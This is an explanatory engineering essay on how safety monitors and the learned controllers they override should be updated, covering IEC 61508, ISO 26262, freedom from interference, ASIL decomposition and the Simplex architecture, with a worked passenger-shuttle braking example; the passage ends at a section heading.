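# Separate update routes for safety monitors and the learned controllers they watch

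## What safety monitors and learned controllers are, and how updates reach them

A safety monitor is a component that watches a machine while it runs and overrides the main controller when the machine is about to cross a safety limit. Engineers pair monitors with controllers that they cannot fully check in advance. Learned controllers are a growing class of these. Their behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody can confirm what the finished model will do by reading it line by line. The monitor for such a controller is usually a short conventional program that a reviewer can read in full.

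Safety monitors and learned controllers are both software. A developer may retrain a learned controller every few weeks and send the machine an update that replaces the old version. A new version of the monitor can arrive in the same update or separately, or the monitor can stay unchanged from the day the machine entered service.

### The parts and their names

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic and software systems responding correctly to a hazard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard for it, IEC 61508. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), the IEC's introduction to that standard, uses an electric motor as an example. A heat sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is part of functional safety. Special insulation that withstands the heat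 guards against the same hazard, but it isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't have to respond to anything.

Engineers must also decide how sure they need to be that the protection will work. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover cuts the power and applies a brake. How sure engineers must be that the brake will work depends on whether a failure would bruise the operator's hand or amputate it, and on whether people lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. An integrity level grades how sure they must be. IEC 61508 has four levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and training slides on the standard (IEC, 2022) give a range of risk reduction for each. The range is a factor of 10 to 100 for SIL 1 and rises tenfold per level, reaching 10,000 to 100,000 for SIL 4. If a hazard would kill one person about every ten years, a SIL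 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 would lower that to one death about every 800 years.

Carmakers use an adaptation, ISO 26262, which is voluntary. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines its grades as ASIL A to ASIL D, with D the most stringent. Software that carries no safety requirement is labelled QM, for quality management, which is not an ASIL. According to slides from the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, the grade depends on the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, an explainer from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, gives the example of a speedometer that reads zero from the moment the car starts. The driver notices and can drive carefully or call a tow truck, so the fault could rate QM, in contrast to failed brakes. The ratings rest partly on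 estimates of exposure and controllability, and Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, suggested that purpose-built experiments could put more data behind those estimates.

A learned controller is a component that chooses the system's actions and whose behaviour comes from training. Some drivers already own one in openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that uses a neural network to help keep a car in its lane. Its monitor is a separate microcontroller called the panda, which sits between openpilot and the car, as comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains. The panda blocks openpilot's commands once the driver touches the brake, and it limits the commands that it lets through. Under the sideways limit given in comma.ai's *Safety*, the car takes 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move one metre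 off its line.

When a monitor intervenes, engineers call the event a trip, and the simple action or controller that takes over is the fallback. In a car, the fallback can be full braking. The monitor has to trip while the fallback can still prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The fallback is easier for openpilot because a driver is supposed to be watching the road, so comma.ai can treat doing nothing as always safe, an assumption that does not hold for a vehicle that has to stop itself.

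In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system for avoiding ground collisions, which the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

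The controller in that story was a human being, and the monitor still worked. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that in designs of this kind, such as the Simplex family, engineers need not verify the safety mechanism again when the main controller changes, because the monitor does not depend on how that controller works inside. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller, and that the safety guarantees fail when the real machine differs too much from the mathematical model behind them. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) makes the same idea part of an industry standard for drones. It classes the learned controller as one kind of "complex function" and calls the fallback a "recovery function". The 2021 revision lets manufacturers upgrade the controller after certification with only small changes to the approval.

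The ASTM definitions also show that "the monitor" covers four parts in practice. One function checks the sensor data, another detects when the controller misbehaves, a fallback generates safe commands, and a switch selects whether the controller's or the fallback's commands reach the machine. All four need assurance to the level set by the safety assessment. Even an update to the sensor check alone changes the safety mechanism.

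A monitor gives little protection if a single event or defect can disable both it and the controller. This is called a common cause failure, and it affects components that engineers had treated as independent. ISO illustrates a closely related failure with two temperature sensors that check each other, where the system shuts down if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift the same way, the difference stays small and the error goes unnoticed. ISO distinguishes this from a cascading failure, in which a fault in one component causes another to fail. A bad update can cause either kind. It can introduce the same defect into the controller and the monitor, or it can install a controller that uses so much of a shared processor that the monitor runs too late. Engineers use the term "freedom from interference" for protection against the second problem.

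### The stages of an update route

Hobbs and colleagues' claim concerns the monitor's logic, not whether the vehicle still runs the program that somebody verified. That depends on the update route, meaning everything between a proposed change and the running software.

An update to a monitor starts with an engineer changing its code, or just a number in it such as a braking distance. The code may do exactly what the engineer intended and still be wrong, because the requirement was wrong. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of primary causes to the specification and 20% to changes made after the system had entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery, but 20% is still a large share.

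Building turns source code, libraries and settings into the file that the machine runs. If the build uses an outdated library or a settings file for a different vehicle, the program no longer matches the source that reviewers read. Engineers then verify the built program through review, analysis and testing. Verification goes wrong when the tests run on a different build from the one that ships, or when the tester shares the author's misunderstanding and tests for the wrong thing.

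In signing, someone who holds a secret cryptographic key uses it to attach a signature to the file, and the vehicle rejects any file without a valid one. The signature proves who approved the file, but not that the file is correct. If the build server's output is signed automatically, the signature does not even show that a person looked at the file.

During delivery, the right file can go to the wrong vehicles or miss some vehicles, leaving the fleet with a mixture of versions for weeks. Installation can stop halfway when the power fails, or it can succeed but leave two programs that no longer use the same format for the messages between them. Rolling back means restoring the previous version, which may contain the defect that the update was meant to fix or may not work with the current controller. Signing, delivery, installation and rollback make up the update channel, the technical part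 of the route.

Tesla went through most of these stages in a single weekend. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) describes a firmware release sent over the air late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, to drivers testing its driver-assistance software. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. The release had broken communication between two chips when a car woke from a standby mode, so the neural networks that read the video ran erratically and gave wrong speeds for other vehicles. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off the warnings and emergency braking, went back to an older version, or did both. Engineers found the cause that evening, tested a fix overnight and began sending it out on Monday. By October 29, when Tesla filed the report, all but 17 of the 11,704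 affected cars had the fix, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

This case applies only in part, because emergency braking that depends on neural networks is not the simple, conventional monitor described above. It does show that a fault can reach a safety function through the systems around it, and the emergency response left some drivers without automatic braking for a time. But a fast update channel that reached every car kept the episode short. Anyone who wants monitor updates to travel slowly and separately has to explain how a broken monitor would be repaired.

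### Three questions inside "independent"

Engineers often say that a monitor has an "independent update route" without separating three questions: who may change the monitor, who verifies the change, and when the change ships.

A monitor that runs on its own chip still needs rules for changing its code. comma.ai argues in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that openpilot's functional safety does not depend on the neural network, so people may alter the models freely as long as they leave the driver monitoring and the code on the panda, where the monitor runs, alone. This is a good argument for letting the controller change without the monitor, though it relies on driver monitoring more than the claim suggests, since the design's first principle is that the driver pays attention. People can still rewrite the panda's code, under conditions set out in *Safety*. Anyone who changes the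 safety code in their own version loses the right to use the openpilot trademark. They must also keep the full safety test suite, pass all of it, and add any tests their changes require. comma.ai bans those who break the rules from its servers.

So almost anyone may change this monitor if they accept the consequences, but comma.ai still controls much of the verification by keeping the tests fixed.

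A company can also separate the people but not the timing, by giving the monitor its own authors and reviewers while still shipping it in every controller release. In the reverse case, the monitor ships on its own schedule, perhaps once a year, but the controller team writes and tests it. This is more deceptive because the release schedule makes the two programs look separate, yet a mistaken belief about how the brakes behave can still enter both.

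### A shuttle and four arrangements

For example, a passenger shuttle with a top speed of 8 m/s (just under 30 km/h) might use a learned controller called a planner to choose its path and speed. The developer replaces the planner every two weeks. A short monitor program, written by hand, runs alongside the planner. It checks the distance to obstacles and brakes when one is too near. This braking is the fallback, and it does not depend on the planner's output.

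The operator of such a shuttle can choose among four arrangements for the monitor.

| Arrangement | Who may change the monitor | Who verifies the change | When it ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | Nobody, once the shuttle is in service | Verification happens once, before service | Never |
| Joint release | The team that assembles the release | The same team tests planner and monitor as one package | Every two weeks, with the planner |
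| One channel, separate approval and signing | A monitor team | Reviewers outside the planner team, who hold their own signing key | Through the planner's delivery system, but only with the monitor key's signature |
| Fully separate channel | A monitor team | Reviewers outside the planner team | On its own schedule, with its own keys, delivery, installer and rollback |

If the monitor is never updated, no faulty or malicious update can reach the braking program. But a defect found in the second year remains until someone withdraws the shuttles or replaces the part by hand.

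A joint release replaces the planner and monitor together as one tested package. Passengers never ride with an untested combination, which is an advantage when the two programs exchange messages. However, a single bad build can damage both, and the monitor goes through the whole update route every two weeks even when nobody had a reason to change it.

The monitor and the planner can share one delivery channel but have separate approval and signing, which takes decisions about monitor updates away from the planner team. The shuttle's installer accepts a new monitor only if the monitor's reviewers have signed the file, so a rushed planner release cannot change the monitor's braking distance without their signature. Both programs still depend on the same installer, and a defect in it can corrupt both.

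A fully separate channel also removes the shared installer. The operator then has to maintain two sets of keys and two delivery systems, and track which monitor version runs with which planner version across the fleet. If that record is wrong, a vehicle may carry passengers while running a pair of versions that were never tested together.

If a learned controller changes every few weeks, may its safety monitor be included in the same updates, checked and signed by the same people, or does it need its own update route? Does the answer for vehicles also apply to large language models, whose monitors are often trained classifiers themselves?

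## Separating critical from non-critical software

Before engineers can decide how to update a monitor, they have to know which other software could make it fail. Under both ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, engineers first rate the hazards and give each safety requirement an integrity level. They then either develop all the software to the highest level or prove that the less critical parts cannot disturb the critical ones.

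### Rating the hazards

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard for severity (up to S3), exposure (up to E4) and controllability (up to C3, the hardest to control), and a table converts the three scores into an ASIL grade. The shuttle's main hazard is that the planner drives it into a pedestrian. A collision at 8 m/s could be fatal (S3), people walk near the route for much of the day (E4), and nobody on board is ready to brake (C3). Only this combination gives ASIL D. On a route where pedestrians were less common (E3), the same hazard would rate ASIL C.

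Needless full braking is also a hazard, because standing passengers can fall. If engineers score it S2, E4 and C3, it rates ASIL C. The monitor as described doesn't prevent this, because it checks only the distance to obstacles and a planner can brake hard on an empty road. One remedy is a small, conventional limit in the brake controller that caps the planner's braking at a gentle level, so that only the monitor can command full braking.

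The software that carries out a requirement then takes on that requirement's grade. When software with different grades shares a computer, ISO 26262 applies the highest grade to all of it unless the elements meet the criteria for coexistence. Those criteria are in clause 6 of Part 9, according to the contents of BSI's *Road vehicles* (2018), the British edition of that part. *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, calls applying the highest grade throughout "Maximum ASIL Design" and keeping different grades "Mixed ASIL Design".

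The maximum design is common in hardware. Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* reports that most chips have a single grade throughout, because mixing grades on one chip is difficult. The maximum design suits a learned planner badly because the software methods in ISO 26262 start from a written specification that reviewers can trace into the code, and no such specification produced the planner's behaviour. That leaves the mixed design, which requires developers to prove freedom from interference.

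### Three kinds of interference

TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a white paper from a supplier of software tools, reproduces the ISO definition, under which one element is free from interference from another if no failure of the second can cause the first to fail. The shuttle's monitor must be free from interference by the planner, but the planner need not be free from interference by the monitor, whose job is to override it. ISO 26262 distinguishes interference through memory, through timing and execution, and through the exchange of information.

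Memory interference happens when the planner writes to memory that belongs to the monitor. A bug could change a stored braking distance from 8 metres to 0.8. A memory protection unit is a circuit in the processor that checks every memory access against a table of permitted addresses and blocks any outside it. A hypervisor is a thin layer of software that lets several operating systems share one chip and keeps each in its own memory. Lucas, Chappuis and colleagues describe one in *VOSYSmonitor, a TrustZone-based Hypervisor for ISO 26262 Mixed-critical System*. It runs a safety-critical system beside Linux. The hardware marks the critical system's memory as secure, so Linux cannot read or write to it, and the hypervisor periodically checks that the marking is still correct. Their employer sells this hypervisor and developed it to ASIL C, one grade below the ASIL D that the shuttle needs. They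 list a competitor, Green Hills' INTEGRITY multivisor, as certified to ASIL D.

Timing interference makes the monitor run late, even though its memory is intact. If the shuttle brakes at 4 m/s², it stops from full speed in 8 metres, and a half-second delay adds another 4 metres. A time budget prevents this by reserving a minimum share of the processor for the monitor. In the hypervisor that Lucas and colleagues describe, the critical system has priority on its core, and Linux can use that core only when no real-time task is waiting.

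Engineers usually add a watchdog, a timer that resets the processor unless a program restarts the count at regular intervals. In *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* (Electronic Design, 2012), a developer at the operating-system company QNX notes that the watchdog cannot detect a deadlock among programs that have no part in restarting it. He recommends also checking that programs are making progress, for example by confirming that one process has received and handled a message from another. On the shuttle, such a check could confirm that the monitor has processed a new obstacle reading in its last cycle.

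Interference through the exchange of information covers messages that arrive damaged, late, twice or not at all. A checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents, reveals damage. A counter that goes up by one with each message reveals losses, repeats and changes of order, and a time limit catches late messages. The planner can also interfere without sending the monitor anything, by flooding a network that carries the monitor's sensor readings. *AUTOSAR & Functional Safety* (Favaro and Olig, 2013) calls such a sender a "babbling idiot".

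A checksum cannot show whether the sender's value was right. If the planner calculates a wrong speed and packs it correctly, the message passes every check. The shuttle's monitor avoids this problem because it does not use the planner's output.

ISO 26262 requires proof of freedom from interference but lets engineers choose the mechanisms, and practitioners disagree about how much careful programming can achieve. ZVEI defines "silent software" as code that does not disturb other software's memory, because its programmers check every index and pointer, and calls it "implicitly safe" if it also meets timing conditions. Favaro and Olig consider it unrealistic to rely on careful construction, because broken software cannot repair itself and can break in too many unknown ways. They want the underlying platform to provide the protection. Their position fits a learned planner better, since a claim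 that the planner is silent would have to cover its code and the libraries beneath it, and somebody would have to renew that claim every two weeks.

On newer vehicles, the software platform itself makes separation harder. AUTOSAR, an industry partnership, publishes a "Classic" platform for small controllers and an "Adaptive" one for the powerful computers on which a learned planner is likely to run. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) reports that the Classic platform has robust safety mechanisms and that achieving the same on the Adaptive one is significantly challenging. This favours putting the monitor on separate hardware, as comma.ai does with the panda. Some chips include a separate area for this purpose. Texas Instruments describes a "safety island" with its own voltage, clock and reset, which can keep working when the main part of the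 chip crashes.

### Dependent failure analysis

Partitions stop a planner fault from spreading to the monitor, but they do not help if both programs rely on the same faulty part. To find such weaknesses, engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis, which covers cascading and common cause failures. Clause 7 of Part 9 sets the requirements, and an informative annex gives a framework for identifying the failures. In practice, engineers list everything that two elements share, work out how a fault in each shared item could violate the safety requirement, and either remove the dependence or add a way to detect the fault in time.

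For the shuttle, the list might begin like this.

| Shared item | How one fault could defeat both programs | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage drop stops the planner and the monitor together | A separate supply, and brakes that engage when power fails |
| Obstacle sensor | Dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian from both | A second sensor of a different type for the monitor |
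| Compiler and maths library | The same calculation error enters both programs | A different library for the monitor, and tests on the compiled program |
| Vehicle data file | A wrong vehicle mass makes both underestimate the braking distance | A separate copy with its own review |
| Development staff | One mistaken belief about the brakes shapes both programs | Authors and reviewers from outside the planner team |
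| Installer | A bad planner update overwrites part of the monitor | A lock on the monitor's memory, or an installer developed to ASIL D |

Analog Devices gives a smaller example, a chip that carries video from a forward camera with an ASIL B requirement and a reversing camera with none. Completely separating the two channels, with their own clocks, power supplies and memories, is the most effective solution, but it is the most expensive and usually feasible only in a new design. Alternatively, the chip can detect a fault in the reversing channel and switch that channel off, if the chip maker developed its parts for a safety grade. The last option is to leave detection to the wider system, for example by checking the video data from the camera through to the main computer.

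A reader commenting on the article notes that it deals with random hardware faults and asks about systematic ones. Lucas and colleagues describe a systematic fault as one that always appears when the same conditions occur. Such faults matter for updates because a defective update puts the same fault in every vehicle that installs it, while a random fault, such as a worn-out memory cell, usually affects one vehicle. Duplicating the hardware doesn't protect against a systematic fault if both copies run the faulty program.

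Learned components add another shared weakness. Fog can blind a sensor that is working as designed, so no part has failed in the usual sense. Carmakers address such shortcomings under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) proposes extending dependent failure analysis to include them. For the shuttle, engineers would then check whether the conditions that cause planner errors also hide obstacles from the monitor.

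### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Clause 5 of Part 9 governs ASIL decomposition, which lets engineers split one safety requirement between two elements and, in many cases, develop one or both to a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Some reviews and the integration of the two elements still follow the original grade, so engineers write it in brackets. The last pair, for example, becomes D(D) and QM(D).

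The shuttle's original requirement, at ASIL D, is that it must not drive into an obstacle. Engineers can split it as follows:

- The monitor applies full braking whenever an obstacle comes within the stopping distance. This requirement is D(D).
- The planner chooses a path and speed that keep the shuttle clear of obstacles. This requirement is QM(D).

Each part has to meet the original requirement by itself, so the monitor has to stop the shuttle in time even if the planner heads straight for a wall. The monitor therefore has to meet ASIL D in full, however well the planner drives. In return, the developer can retrain the planner under ordinary quality management. The other two splits would give the planner its own ASIL grade, which the developer would have to justify again after each retraining.

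The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* explains that otherwise both requirements inherit the original grade. The planner would then need ASIL D, which the developer was trying to avoid. Meeting that grade because of one overlooked dependence can take far more work than removing the dependence.

Independence rules out both cascading and common cause failures, so it is a stricter condition than freedom from interference, which rules out only cascading failures. ISO 26262 also uses "independence" to mean organisational separation between the people who perform a task.

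Engineers could avoid decomposition by assigning the whole ASIL D requirement to the monitor and none of it to the planner. They would then appear to need only freedom from interference between the two, but an ASIL D monitor must withstand anything that could stop it from braking. They would therefore still have to analyze the power supply, the sensor and the installer, as they would with decomposition.

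### How process plants separate control from protection

Chemical plants face a similar choice. A basic process control system keeps temperatures and pressures in their normal range, and a safety instrumented system shuts the process down if that fails. IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 to these plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511's first part, and the clause numbers below come from that text. IEC published a second edition in 2016, so an assessor should check the clause numbers against the edition in use.

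IEC 61508 allows safety and non-safety software to share a computer. Part 3 of the 2010 edition treats all the software as safety-related unless the design prevents failures of the non-safety functions from affecting the safety functions. Where software on one computer implements safety functions of different levels, engineers can justify treating the functions differently by showing that they are independent in both space (memory) and time (processor time). ISO 26262 sets closely similar conditions.

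IEC 61511 contains a similar rule in clause 11.2.2, with a note recommending separation wherever practicable. Under clause 11.2.4, a plant that does not want to qualify its control system to the standard must keep that system separate and independent enough to leave the safety system's integrity intact, although the two may exchange operating data. Clause 11.2.10 lets the two systems share a device, such as a sensor or valve, only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable, because the failure of a shared sensor can upset the process and disable the protection at the same time. The shuttle has the same problem if its planner and monitor share an obstacle sensor.

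The standard also limits how much a plant can rely on an unqualified controller. Clause 8.2.2 forbids assuming a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years of continuous operation. Under clause 9.4.2, a plant that uses such a controller as a protective layer can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of less than 10. ISO 26262's D(D) and QM(D) split is stricter, since it gives the planner no credit for reducing risk. Both standards allow separate systems to be combined, and a note in IEC 61511 gives the example of a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system that together satisfy a SIL 3 requirement.

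These figures show why shared causes matter, although they do not apply to vehicles. If the shuttle's planner fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the monitor independently misses one demand in 1,000, both fail together once in 100 million hours. But if one planner failure in 50 comes from an update that also disables the monitor, both fail together about once in 5 million hours, or some 20 times as often. A more reliable monitor would hardly reduce that rate. Clause 9.5 therefore requires plants to assess common cause failures between the control system and its protective layers, although the assessment may be qualitative.

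### The installer, the bootloader and the configuration store

Run-time partitions protect the monitor only once they are in place. When the shuttle starts, a small program called the bootloader runs first, before any partitions exist. It loads the hypervisor, which reads its settings from a configuration store and divides the memory accordingly. The planner and the monitor start after that.

The planner's installer can damage the monitor before the hypervisor loads it. Suppose the installer has permission to write to all of the shuttle's permanent storage, and a fault makes it write part of a new planner over the monitor while the shuttle is parked. At the next start, the hypervisor loads the damaged monitor and isolates it from the planner as designed, but the monitor no longer protects the shuttle.

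A bad configuration can have the same effect without changing the monitor's code. Texas Instruments describes firewalls in its chips that accept or reject traffic according to configuration settings. An update that changes those settings could give the planner access to the monitor's memory. A wrong braking distance in the store could make the monitor brake too late. In the product that Lucas and colleagues describe, a setting fixed at compilation can also matter, because it determines how often the hypervisor tests its own isolation.

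Under the coexistence rule, an installer that can overwrite an ASIL D monitor is an element whose failure can cause that monitor to fail. Engineers can then either develop the installer to ASIL D or use hardware to prevent it from writing to the monitor's memory. The same reasoning applies to the bootloader and to any program that can change the monitor's settings. This conclusion is an inference from ISO's definitions, in which an element can be any hardware or software part of a system. The inference is strong because the definition of interference contains no exception for faults that occur while the vehicle is parked.

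IEC 61511 comes closer to stating it outright. A note to clause 11.2.2 explains that safety functions are adequately independent when neither failures of non-safety functions nor programming access to the non-safety software can cause them to fail dangerously. For the shuttle, this would mean that a technician must not be able to disable the monitor by installing a new planner. Notes in IEC standards explain requirements without adding new ones, but an assessor would need a good reason to ignore this one. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders used programming access to reach a plant's safety controllers directly.

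Authenticated start-up solves part of the problem. Lucas and colleagues describe a chain of trust in which each program can be authenticated before it runs, starting from a component that engineers trust without checking it. This would catch the half-overwritten monitor in the example above, but not a faulty monitor with a valid signature.

Texts on vehicle software also treat updates and settings as safety matters. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) includes requirements for configurable software. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2024) lists correctly updating mixed-criticality applications as one of the platform's safety requirements. ISO's *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (ISO 24089, 2023) covers how organisations manage updates but does not prescribe a technology. Where UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software updates applies, carmakers must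 also comply with it.

None of these scopes or requirements prescribes a separate update route for a safety monitor. Practitioners justify one by arguing that the monitor must be independent of the controller. Anyone who prefers a joint release can argue for it from the same rules, but must show that the shared installer, keys and settings cannot defeat the monitor.

### Standards for learned components in late 2026

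The standards above date from before learned controllers were common in vehicles. The most useful text on classifying such components is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full. The report gives guidance, not requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It also warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested.

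The report classifies AI by how it is used and how well engineers can assure it. At usage levels A1 and A2, AI is part of a safety-related system. At levels B1 and B2, it is used only as a development tool. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation (for example, by a sandbox or hypervisor) and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function. Engineers can assure Class I components with existing standards and Class II components with additional methods, but no adequate methods are known for Class III.

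Level D is attractive because the existing standards then suffice for every class, and the component may even keep learning in service. Even with good partitions, though, the shuttle's planner matches the report's example for level C, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An updated planner that takes more risks may trip the monitor every day instead of once a month. If the monitor misses one demand in 1,000, the expected time between misses on one shuttle falls from about 83 years to less than three.

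So level C is the safer reading for this planner, although TR 5469 does not discuss shuttles. IEC 61511 addresses the same issue by requiring the safety specification to state the assumed demand rate (clause 10.3.1). Freedom from interference keeps a new planner from damaging the monitor but does not guarantee that the monitor is still reliable enough for the number of times it will have to brake.

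ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to BSI, the project is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the scope of Part 1 includes conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The shuttle uses this arrangement. The specification was still a draft in spring 2026. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on April 11, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

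For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. The draft from that August, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying AI (14.8.3), so it covers updates to the planner. It also has an annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. None of the clause headings refers to a separate update route for a conventional monitor, so engineers still have to rely on ISO 26262 for that part of the argument.

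ISO 26262 is under revision. In January 2024, the safety company UL predicted in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* that the third edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning and appear in 2027. By March 3, 2026, Part 9, which contains the rules on coexistence and decomposition, had only reached the end of comments on a second working draft, according to ISO's entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9*. Several stages normally follow a working draft, so 2027 looks optimistic for that part.

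IEC has also been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508 to replace the 2010 edition, which TR 5469 uses. Annex A of TR 5469 examines how far the software methods in Part 3 of IEC 61508 apply to AI components. A developer who designs a shuttle to the 2010 and 2018 editions should record those years in the safety case, because a later assessor may be working from different clauses.

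## Writing a monitor that does not depend on the controller's version

Partitions and locked memory protect the monitor's program from a new planner, but they don't ensure that the monitor's limits are still safe for that planner. If engineers tuned those limits to the previous planner's behavior, the monitor can run without a fault on its own processor and still brake too late for the new planner. Engineers can avoid this by writing a monitor whose safety argument holds for any planner. They usually do so with the Simplex architecture, which its inventors designed for software upgrades.

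### An architecture for upgrades

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), of the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, described Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They worried about factories that no longer dared to change their software. In one anecdote, a research department developed a method that improved yield and quality and demonstrated it on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopted it. The software change was small, but the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production completely.

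Critical systems often ran the same program on several computers and used the majority's output. Sha and colleagues point out that this works badly for upgrades, a problem they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system uses the faulty output.

Simplex avoids the paradox by checking how the machine behaves. The old and new controllers may give different commands, as long as each keeps the machine within its limits. Sha and colleagues divide the machine's states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and the hazardous states between them. For the shuttle, driving with 50 metres of clear road is operational, travelling at 8 m/s with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead is hazardous, and hitting a pedestrian is a mishap.

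A trusted component called the safety unit sits between the new controller and the rest of the machine. The controller can communicate with the outside only through the safety unit, so the safety unit can cut it off. Engineers can also give the safety unit priority on the processor.

A new controller takes over in stages. It first receives live data and calculates commands that the system observes but does not use. Once its output has settled, the system switches from the old controller to the new one. Without this parallel run, the changeover itself could jolt the machine.

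Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. They invited audiences to rewrite the controller while it was running and to add any bugs they liked. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. A second prototype with three computers withstood malicious changes by someone with full administrator rights on one of them. Both were bench demonstrations reported by their builders, but letting audiences sabotage the controller is a fair test of the central claim.

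In the original design, the safety unit had no update route of its own. It was another replaceable component and could run under the same management program as the controllers. According to the published theorem, the three-computer version tolerates an unlimited number of errors in the complex controller, but the theorem does not cover a bad update to the safety unit.

### The recoverable region and the switching rule

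*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "recoverable region" for the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. The speeding car two feet from a wall, described earlier, is already outside this region.

The monitor checks the machine at regular intervals. Let R be the recoverable region, x the machine's current state and T the time between checks. Let Reach(x, T) be every state that the machine could enter before the next check, whatever the controller commands. The rule has two branches:

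- If all of Reach(x, T) lies inside R, the controller stays in charge until the next check.
- Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

The proof goes one check at a time, starting with the machine inside R. The monitor leaves the controller in charge only after establishing that every state the machine can reach before the next check is inside R, so the machine will still be inside R at that check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over from a state inside R, and by the definition of R it can keep the machine safe from there. The same argument applies at every later check.

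This proof uses no property of the controller. It holds for "whatever the controller commands", whether the planner is good, broken or written by an attacker. The proof does require facts about the fallback, the machine's physical response and the monitor's timing, but a new planner changes none of these.

### Working out the shuttle's limit

For the shuttle, the state is its speed and distance to the nearest obstacle, and the fallback is full braking. The earlier example of a delayed monitor assumed braking at 4 m/s². This calculation uses 3 m/s², because the monitor's limit must be based on braking the shuttle can still achieve with worn pads and a full load. It also allows 0.5 seconds between the monitor tripping and the brakes taking hold.

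The shuttle travels at constant speed during the delay and then slows to a stop:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 8 m/s, this gives 8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 3) = 14.7 metres, which is the edge of the recoverable region at that speed. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, during which the shuttle can travel another 0.8 metres. The monitor therefore has to brake if the obstacle is closer than 15.5 metres.

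Without the extra 0.8 metres, the monitor would use 14.7 metres and let the planner continue if it found an obstacle at 14.8. At the next check the obstacle would be 14.0 metres away, and the shuttle would then hit it at 2 m/s.

On a wet road, where the brakes may slow the shuttle at only 2 m/s², the total rises to 20.8 metres. The table shows the effect of several changes, each made on its own, at the shuttle's top speed.

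| Change | Term affected | Distance at which the monitor must brake |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15.5 m |
| New planner | None | 15.5 m |
| Wet road, braking at 2 m/s² | Braking | 20.8 m |
| Slower brakes, delay of 0.8 s | Delay | 17.9 m |
| Checks every 0.2 s | Check cycle | 16.3 m |
| Top speed raised to 10 m/s | Speed, in every term | 22.7 m |

Engineers could use the wet-road figure all year. This is simple, but on dry roads the shuttle would often brake needlessly, which is a hazard. They could instead add a rain sensor, which can fail, or lower the top speed in bad weather. If the obstacle sensor has a range of only 18 metres, a wet-road limit of 7.3 m/s keeps the stopping distance just within that range.

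The formula also assumes that obstacles stand still. The shuttle needs about 3.3 seconds to stop, counted from the monitor's last check before it trips, and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers nearly 5 metres in that time. Engineers can add those 5 metres to the formula, but that would not protect someone who steps out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 8 m/s. That situation is outside the recoverable region as soon as it begins, so only a lower speed near parked vans would help.

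### How a dependence on the planner can slip in

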